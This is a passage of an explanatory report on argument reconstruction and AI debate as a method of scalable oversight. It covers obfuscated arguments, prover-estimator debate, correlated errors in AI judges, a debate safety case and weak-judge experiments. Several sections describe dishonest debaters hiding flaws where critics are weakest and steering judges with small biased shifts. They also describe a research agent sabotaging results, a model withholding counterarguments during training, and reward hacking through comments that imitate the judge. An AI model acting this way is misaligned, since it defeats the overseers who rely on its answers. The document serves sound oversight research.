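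Real annotations show the same thing. For *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026), twelve people labelled the arguments in Swiss voting brochures, which have the same content in four languages. All twelve gave the same label to only about 30 per cent of the components. Their overall agreement was 0.548 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for larger groups. Most disagreements were about whether a component was a claim or a premise, and one Italian annotator used "claim" far more than most of the others.

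Yet SwissBERT, a small model trained on these labels, reached a macro-F1 of 0.859 against the majority vote, while GPT-5.4, prompted without examples, scored 0.556. SwissBERT had learned where these annotators drew the line between claims and premises, and GPT-5.4 had not, so the gap is poor evidence that SwissBERT understands arguments much better.

The gap was smaller when the models had to identify which statement each component supported or attacked. SwissBERT scored 0.477 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.315, counting only the components that each model had labelled correctly. Training on the group's habits evidently helped less with this task, and the low scores are more likely to reflect real difficulty in following the arguments.

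An answer key can also contain plain mistakes, as the recheck of GPT-5.2's answers about abortion suggested. In a similar 2025 check of GPT-4o, Pietroń and colleagues blamed the annotators for 13 of 31 disagreements, but most of the rest were the model's errors.

### A practical order of checks

Someone who needs to rely on a reconstruction will usually have no answer key. They can use five checks instead, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

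One check is to run the reconstruction several times and compare the content of the results. It does not matter if one run splits a premise that another keeps whole, but if two runs give different conclusions, at least one may have misread the text. Disagreement also shows where the text is ambiguous. About 70 per cent of the reconstructions from Betz and Richardson's model were valid, but when they pooled several attempts at each text, nearly every text in their synthetic dataset had at least one valid reconstruction. Repeated runs do not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Adding a second model reduces that risk, though two models can share a misreading.

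Testing a reconstruction's validity with a solver reveals missing premises and lost qualifications, including the one in the reference argument about promises. The translation into logic seems fairly reliable, since an expert found that 207 of 209 translations in the GAAR study were correct. But a distorted reconstruction passes the test if it is valid, and an accurate reconstruction of an invalid argument fails, so a failed test is a reason to reread the text before adding a premise.

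One check is to **ask the author**, since only they can say directly which assumption they had in mind. A specific question works better than asking whether the reconstruction looks right. In the bus argument, one could ask the speaker, "If the 7:40 does run tomorrow, is the holiday still a reason not to count on it?" A yes would rule out the timetable premise and suggest something like crowding. This check fails if the author is unavailable, has forgotten, or disowns a premise that now looks weak. It is also less useful for texts like the encyclopedia articles, whose authors mostly describe other people's arguments.

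**Planting a known flaw** tests the model rather than a particular reconstruction. The tester adds a fallacy to a sound argument and sees whether the reconstruction preserves it. Ryu and colleagues made their fallacious arguments in a similar way, giving GPT-5.2 an argument, its reconstruction and a randomly chosen fallacy to add, so that the flaw would affect the main reasoning and not a side remark. The check catches models that are too charitable, such as Betz and Richardson's, which learned to turn every text, however fallacious, into a valid argument. It may miss subtler flaws than the planted ones. The tester should also include some unaltered arguments, because a model that found fallacies everywhere would otherwise pass.

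Testing a model on unfamiliar text can help show whether it is reconstructing an argument or recalling one. The text can be an unpublished passage or a famous argument with its premises changed to support a different conclusion. If the model still gives the famous conclusion, it is probably relying on memory. A low score on new text is harder to interpret, because the subject or the writing may be more difficult, so the familiar and unfamiliar passages should be similar in length and structure. New passages also need new reference answers, and whoever writes those answers should list every reading they would accept.

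## How reconstruction errors affect a debate

Debaters and judges cannot run all of these checks on every argument, so some misreadings will go undetected. A benchmark counts every misreading as an error, but in a debate a misreading matters only if it changes the verdict. That depends on who made it and whether anyone else has a reason to point it out.

### Four errors and their effects

The table applies four errors to the bus argument, in which the public holiday and Nina's knee are separate reasons not to count on the 7:40.

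| Error | Example | Effect on the verdict | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed premise | The critic overlooks the assumption that the 7:40 does not run on public holidays | A flaw stays hidden | Nobody in the debate |
| Invented premise | The critic refutes "no buses run on public holidays" | A good argument may lose to a straw man | The speaker, by disowning the premise |
| Wrong link | The critic refutes the timetable premise and says the whole argument has failed | A limited objection looks fatal | The speaker, by pointing to Nina's knee |
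| Missed attack | The judge does not see that the new timetable undermines the point about the holiday | A refuted claim stands | The critic, if a turn remains |

Each side in a debate has a reason to correct the errors that hurt it. Such correction works fairly well for invented premises and wrong links, because these errors appear in a speech that the side they harm can read. The judge can then compare both readings with the original words.

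However, a correction may itself be dishonest. A speaker who did rely on the timetable could claim to have meant that the bus would be crowded. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 account of experiments with human debaters, describe this tactic, in which a debater says something ambiguous and later picks whichever meaning is convenient. Their remedy is cross-examination, which lets the opponent ask a copy of the AI debater, saved when it made the statement, what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to the part of the argument now in dispute. In one version for human debaters, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement answers instead.

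If the critic misses a premise, the error is hard to correct because the speaker has no reason to mention the premise. The judge then sees an argument that has apparently survived an attack. The judge's misreadings are also hard to correct, since the debaters may not find out about them until the verdict. In the wet-lawn example, overlooking one attack reversed the outcome. A judge can also mistake linked premises for independent ones, which makes a fatal objection look minor.

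A judge can count missing support against the speaker. The judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treat a mathematical solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without a complete proof. This rule would be too strict for ordinary arguments, nearly all of which leave something out.

### A worked example

How often would a debate catch a flaw if the critic sometimes misses premises? The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

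- The argument has one false premise, which is unstated 41 per cent of the time.
- The critic recovers 90 per cent of stated premises and 60 per cent of unstated ones.
- If the critic recovers the false premise, there is an 80 per cent chance that it flags the flaw.
- If the critic flags the flaw, there is an 80 per cent chance that the judge believes it.

The 41 per cent is the share of unstated premises in the Arguinas reconstructions. Using it here assumes that flaws are spread evenly over premises, which nobody has measured. The chance of catching the flaw is

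(0.59 × 0.90 + 0.41 × 0.60) × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.50.

If the author always hides the flaw in an unstated premise, the chance falls to

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.38.

Training could push an author towards hiding flaws, even if nobody intended it, because it rewards flaws that critics miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems doing safety research are under pressure to perform well, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

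Suppose the critic recovers unstated premises as often as stated ones, 90 per cent of the time. The catch rate then rises to 58 per cent wherever the flaw is, a gain of 8 percentage points against an author who places flaws at random and 19 against one who hides them. Even a critic who recovered every premise would catch only 64 per cent of flaws, because it would still fail to recognise some false premises and fail to convince the judge about others.

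The example may overstate how often the critic succeeds. It assumes that the judge believes an objection to an unstated premise as readily as one to a stated premise, although the author can deny having relied on the unstated one. If the judge believed only 60 per cent of objections to unstated premises, the catch rate for hidden flaws would be 29 per cent. The example also leaves out false alarms and arguments with several flaws.

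### Recursive debate

In a recursive debate, the debaters break a dispute into smaller ones until they reach a question the judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it.

1. The reviewer says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
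2. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library does not behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer says that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The reviewer's last objection works because it challenges the unstated premise that the documentation describes the version in use. The judge only has to check the version number. A reviewer who overlooked that premise would probably have lost the debate.

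### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate also depends on the critic knowing which part of an argument to dispute. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long, is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But working out which one would help to find the factors, and no known method can factor numbers this large efficiently. If the opponent picks one of the claims anyway, the dishonest debater splits that range in two, and the opponent faces the same problem again.

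This example is easy to recognise as suspicious. Barnes and Christiano also found they could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

Their general recipe is clearest in logic. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

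A

A → F

So F.

If A is false, the first premise is false, and if A is true, the second is. The debater then defends each premise in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that could easily be true or false:

B → A

(B → A) → A

C → (A → F)

(C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

Exactly one of these four premises is false, regardless of whether A, B and C are true. Someone who doesn't know the truth about A, B and C can only guess which premise it is. After ten rounds of splitting, one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 premises is false.

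Perfect reconstruction would not help with this argument, because the argument has no unstated premises, every inference is valid, and the notation makes each premise unambiguous. In the worked example's terms, the critic recovers every premise, but its chance of flagging the false one falls from 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The judge cannot simply reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. An honest debater may also need many steps, all of them essential, and a dishonest critic can say that one must be wrong without saying which. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the debaters had expanded less than half of each argument and already had about 30 statements. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident in a statement to favour the honest side. If 30 independent statements each have a 99 per cent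 chance of being true, the chance that they all are is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or robust enough that many of its steps would have to be false for its conclusion to be false.

### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier debate protocols, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published an alternative, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. In it, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to find a flaw in his probabilities.

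1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

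Alice earns points at the start if her answer fits Bob's estimate. After that, she earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors. Bob loses points if the probabilities he gives the sub-claims in one round don't fit the probability he gave the claim they support in the round before.

Consider the four-premise argument for F. Bob knows that F is false and that one premise must be false, so he gives each premise a 75 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Suppose Alice picks a premise and says that 75 per cent is too low. If the premise is true, she gains 0.25, and if it is false, she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

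0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain close to zero without needing much more computing power than she does.

That result has practical limits. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the right answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such a Bob another way.

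Honest debaters also face a disadvantage. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on ten true sub-claims, all of them essential. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but Bob's account implies that Alice's claim is certainly false. If she challenges one, Bob can spread his error of 0.1 over ten further sub-claims, so that each is off by 0.01.

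To win, Alice therefore needs an argument that does not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When two-thirds of the sub-claims are true and the rule is a majority vote, ρ is about 4. When all q sub-claims are essential, ρ is q. If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even if she is right, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to reject obfuscated ones.

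The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected it.

The newer protocol from Li and colleagues lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. It handles the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. It works for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only through people's answers to questions.

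### Why links matter in these protocols

Li and colleagues point out that Bob only needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to choose where to look, and doesn't need to know which of her sub-claims are false. This makes mistakes about the links between claims especially harmful.

In the compulsory vaccination example, the reconstruction turned four independent reasons against the policy into a single condition requiring all four. If any one reason would really be enough, a false conclusion means that all four are false, and Bob exposes the error whichever he picks. But if the agreed rule requires all four, only one may be false, and Bob then has a one-in-four chance of picking it. This raises ρ from 1 to 4. If the protocol allows a maximum of 3, Alice loses, although her reasons are just as good as before.

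Treating linked premises as independent reasons is more dangerous than the reverse. If the debaters agree to do this, one true premise will seem to establish the conclusion, and a false premise linked to it will not appear to matter. The guarantees then no longer apply, because they assume that the rule for combining the sub-claims is right.

The proofs also assume the claims are precise. In Li and colleagues' model, every claim is a question with a yes-or-no answer, and everyone has already accepted the combining rule. Zhang and colleagues, who prove guarantees for a person questioning a single model, likewise consider only statements expressible as logical propositions with definite truth values. "We shouldn't count on the 7:40 bus" does not qualify until somebody decides what counting on a bus means and what the holiday has to do with it. By then most of the reconstruction is done, and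 if it is wrong, the theorem still holds, but for an argument the speaker did not make.

### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in checking. In their protocol, the person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Their example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule for conflicts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bad schedule breaks one in ten of its requirements and the organiser checks requirements at random. The bad schedule passes ten checks about 35 per cent of the time and 30 checks about 4 per cent of the time. But if the organiser mistakes a met requirement for a broken one 1 per cent of the time, a good schedule passes ten checks 90 per cent of the time and 30 checks only 74 per cent of the time. More checks catch more bad schedules but also reject more good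 ones. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which both kinds of error stay within chosen limits, but users of the protocol must supply realistic error rates.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem a circuit of size s can solve, the judge has to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit of size one million, that is about 23 bits, using logarithms to base 2. This saves the judge a great deal of work, but each reading matters more. A judge who misread 1 per cent of bits at random would make at least one mistake in about 21 per cent of debates in which they inspected 23 bits.

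Repeating a debate can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that people make consistently. The 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with these by assuming that the underlying procedure is safe even when people's answers are systematically wrong, which is a demanding condition. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors. A judge who always reads an ambiguous sentence in favour of their first impression will do so again when the debate is repeated.

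### Honest debaters who mislead

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the debate is not about the cause. The debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points towards neglect.

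Holland and colleagues analyse a simpler version mathematically. Alice reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and Bob can challenge any report that is too inaccurate. Alice shifts every report in the same direction by an amount Δ, which is too small for Bob to challenge successfully. She wins about as often as before, but her reports now carry information about something else. Over T rounds, this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a maximum. A hundred small shifts can therefore carry about as much information as one shift ten times the size.

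A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a drift that persists over many rounds, though this gives the judge more work. A window of 100 rounds can reveal a drift about a tenth as large as a single round can. In the paper's analysis, Alice still wins at least 60 per cent of the time when her claim is true and she does not shift her reports. If she shifts them by more than the detectable amount, she wins less than 1 per cent of the time.

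The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden topic, not whether the judge believes something false. It also concerns small changes to numbers, so it has little bearing on the choice of which inspection report to quote. The bridge example is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't show how often that kind of steering would work.

Reconstruction could help with the bridge, because the suggestion of neglect is an unstated conclusion. Once it is written down, Bob can dispute it and the judge can see that it is irrelevant. Barnes and Christiano added a similar step to their rules after finding that debaters could mislead with true claims. In each round, the debaters can argue about which answer is better given everything said so far, so an honest debater can challenge the overall impression instead of a single sentence.

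### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate. The case rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent close to as good at the debate game as it could be.
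- An agent that plays the game that well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the training continues.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Reconstruction errors mainly threaten the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out over training, so they worry about systematic ones. They also describe a flaw that judges could miss even if they judge each small piece carefully: a word can change its meaning between sub-claims. Suppose a debater argues that a software update is safe and that safe updates are ready for release. The debater uses "safe" to mean "does not crash" when defending the first sub-claim and "will not harm customers" when defending the second. Each sub-claim is true in the sense used to defend it, so a judge who sees only one of them will approve it. Cross-examination could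 expose the change, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

The first claim depends on the agent trying its best during training. A model might withhold some good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. A critic that deliberately ignored an unstated premise would look just like one that had missed it, so we cannot tell from a low rate of successful objections which has happened. Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect such behaviour but say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

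The fourth claim limits where the case applies. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as possible, so they restrict the agent to a closed environment where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. A similarly cautious figure would be the 38 per cent from the worked example rather than the 50, because an agent that wanted to cause harm would put its flaws where critics are weakest.

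Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong version of this case yet. Prover-estimator debate addresses one of its gaps, obfuscated arguments, but only for stable arguments. The sketch does not separately cover whether judges and debaters interpret the claims in the same way, and the example of the shifting word suggests that it should.

### Errors that debaters and judges share

Debate works best when one participant notices what another has missed. But in the safety case, the same agent plays both sides during training, and another AI model stands in for the human judge. Suppose all of them treat the holiday and Nina's knee as linked premises. The critic refutes the timetable premise, the speaker gives up, and the judge rejects the argument. A reply could correct the mistake, but none of them would think to make it because they all share the same misreading.

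AI judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With n judges and an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

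n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Other studies have similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

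None of these studies tested whether different models misread arguments in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer. It found that two kinds of AI judge make errors in the same places, and it lists reading too literally and not knowing unstated conventions among the possible causes. Either would also make a reconstruction wrong. But the data could not distinguish these from other possible causes, such as similar training and disagreement among the human raters.

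The worked example shows how much shared misreadings could matter. Suppose the author always hides the flaw in an unstated premise, and a second critic joins the first. If the two critics' errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the flaw is 1 − 0.52² ≈ 0.73, and the catch rate rises from 38 to 58 per cent. If they always recover or miss the same premises, the catch rate rises only to 46 per cent. More critics of the same kind could never raise it above 48 per cent, because they would all miss the same 40 per cent of unstated premises. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a related reason why debate may fail: debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

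A human judge would not share all of the models' blind spots. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between humans and weaker models, though different blind spots may not be the reason. People also make systematic errors, which debaters trained to win would learn to exploit.

Another option is to use a greater variety of models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, at 93.3 per cent. Small models might be more useful as extra critics than as voters, since a critic that is usually wrong can still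 raise an objection that the others missed, though the judge would have to recognise it among many bad ones.

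## Debate experiments with weaker judges

Most debate experiments record only the judge's verdict, which can be wrong for several reasons. The judge may have failed to understand an objection, understood it but not checked it, or checked it but kept their earlier opinion. Better argument reconstruction would mainly help with the first problem, so it matters which failure the experiments reveal.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

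In the early experiments, judges answered questions about a short story they could not read, while the debaters could quote from it. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 using strong human debaters, as did Khan and colleagues in 2024 using language models. In their review of this work, Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read the story. Some of the gain therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge.

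*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see all the information the debaters had. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is an even weaker baseline when the judge is gullible. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, such a judge is right only about 50 per cent of the time. Michael and others then trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Its verdicts still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and no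 other protocol showed a clear improvement of this kind.

A judge can be highly accurate without providing useful oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever a model says. On grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would usually be right without checking anything. They prefer to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29. In a small test with GPT-4o mini as judge, this gain was largest under debate.

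### Five pairs of debaters and judges

The most detailed study in which judges could see everything is by Elasky and colleagues (May 2026). In their proposer-critic debates, the proposer either writes a program for a competitive programming problem or solves an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which means working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The critic then takes a position, and both make two rounds of speeches. The researchers compared these debates with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and checked the verdicts against hidden tests and grids.

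The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain | Checked in consultancy (%) | Checked in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
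| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge is given a simpler prompt. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, approvals of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while rejections of correct answers hardly changed. Reducing wrongful approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

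One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a target, where a subtree is a node together with everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program also accepted a target of 3. When Qwen3.5-35B judged alone, it went through the sample cases and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried three nodes with a target of 3, which neither debater had done, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

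The critics in this study were free to agree with the proposer. A commenter on a post about the experiment, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. The results are therefore little evidence of how judges would handle a critic trying to mislead them.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

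Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise.

To test the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's score when the judge saw only the proposed answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained. In the other two, it was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pair). All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage cannot explain why only three pairings gained.

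The evidence for the second condition is the drop in checking by the two judges that did not gain. When gpt-oss-20B had only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening to read, it did its own checking in 16 per cent of its correct verdicts. These figures come from Claude Opus, which labelled the judges' behaviour in samples of the transcripts, and no person has checked its labels.

The first condition has better support than the second, but the experiment cannot separate them because both failed on the same two pairings. A judge that simply copied a better critic would also have gained, and the successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics. The transcripts suggest that these judges checked their critics' objections rather than copying them. But checking matters most when critics are unreliable, and these judges' critics objected to a correct answer in at most 3.5 per cent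 of cases.

In one gpt-oss debate, the judge approved an incorrect program with 99 per cent confidence. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, when it should have printed 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge then claimed that the program printed the right answer because it had a special rule for 0, but it had no such rule. The judge also rebutted a distorted version of one of the critic's earlier objections. Tracing the program's few lines for that one input would have shown the error.

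### Replies and stronger judges

The researchers compared full debates with versions that stopped after the critic's opening, and found that the later replies added almost nothing. On the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. With the smaller Qwen pair, the replies changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them in the proposer's favour, but the judge became no more accurate overall. A single critique is also cheaper, costing about $0.13 per puzzle for the Gemini pair, compared with $0.49 for a full debate.

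This result casts some doubt on the idea that debaters will correct each other's misreadings. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row back, but the critic repeated the mistake. Still, programs and grids leave less room for misreading than ordinary prose, so replies may matter more in arguments with unstated premises.

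How much debate helps depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The table gives macro-F1 scores on the programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B as the debater.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

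Debate's score barely changes, while consultancy's rises by almost 13 points. The last difference is not statistically significant. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and verify the program independently, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. In one case, it overruled a proposer and critic who were both right, citing an error that the preceding line of the program prevented. However, simplifying the prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, so it is not a general solution.

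### An audit before deployment

These findings suggest that developers could test debate before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues recommend the following checks on a small sample of the intended tasks with known correct answers.

1. The judge and the critic each mark the same proposed answers, without seeing each other's verdicts.
2. The judge marks the answers again with the critiques in front of it, and the developers look at whether it checks the critic's claims.
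3. The developers use debate only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge does check.

Adding some deliberately false critiques would be sensible, because a judge that accepts them is copying the critic, even if it scores well on the honest ones.

The audit needs reliable reference answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help with oversight. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90 per cent of wrong answers under debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the answer alone. Much of the fault lay with the benchmark. An automated review later flagged 57 per cent of its 1,140 tasks, most often because the instructions had more than one reasonable reading. Debaters could defend a program that fitted one reading but failed tests written for another.

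### Using debate in training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model on competition mathematics, whereas the judges in the earlier experiments marked finished answers. Training this way risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, the model began inserting comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did this almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

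Training against a critic largely prevented this. The judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

Replies helped here, but only with a handicapped judge that could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. Its critics learned to make up quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge focused on the mathematics again and its verdicts stayed accurate for longer. With the normal judge, replies gave no advantage in early runs, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' result.

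Critics also had to keep to a word limit, because without one they won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers think trained debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier problems and found that accuracy rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Another experiment tested a critic's ability to recognize wrong solutions separately from its ability to persuade the judge. When the researchers trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. The results would look the same if the judge had misread the critic's objections.

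### Prior beliefs

A judge who understands an objection may still not change their mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) studied this with 507 people and more than 40 experiments on AI judges. The debates covered little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether a supersonic airliner market already existed when the US set its policy in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned answers, one true and one false. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In some of the AI experiments, the judge's prompt assigned it a belief.

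The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Prior belief | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own | 41.3 | 57.6* |
| GPT-5.2 | None assigned | 84.9 | 90.4* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None assigned | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None assigned | 72.3 | 47.5* |
| GPT-4o | Assigned | 53.8 | 60.9* |
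| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Assigned | 50.3 | 60.1* |
| GPT-5.2 | Assigned | 51.5 | 52.5 |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain from debate is encouraging but uncertain. The debate group started below 50 per cent, and about half of its improvement only brought it up to the level of guessing. Based on the percentages, this group appears to have had 92 people. If so, its final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than chance.

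The title also overstates the case against AI judges, since three of them improved significantly under at least one condition. Judges without assigned beliefs often had the facts already, which left little room to improve. The assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for real ones. Each model had instructions to answer from a given perspective, but also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction. With false assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent.

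Some of the changes had little to do with the arguments. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, and judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

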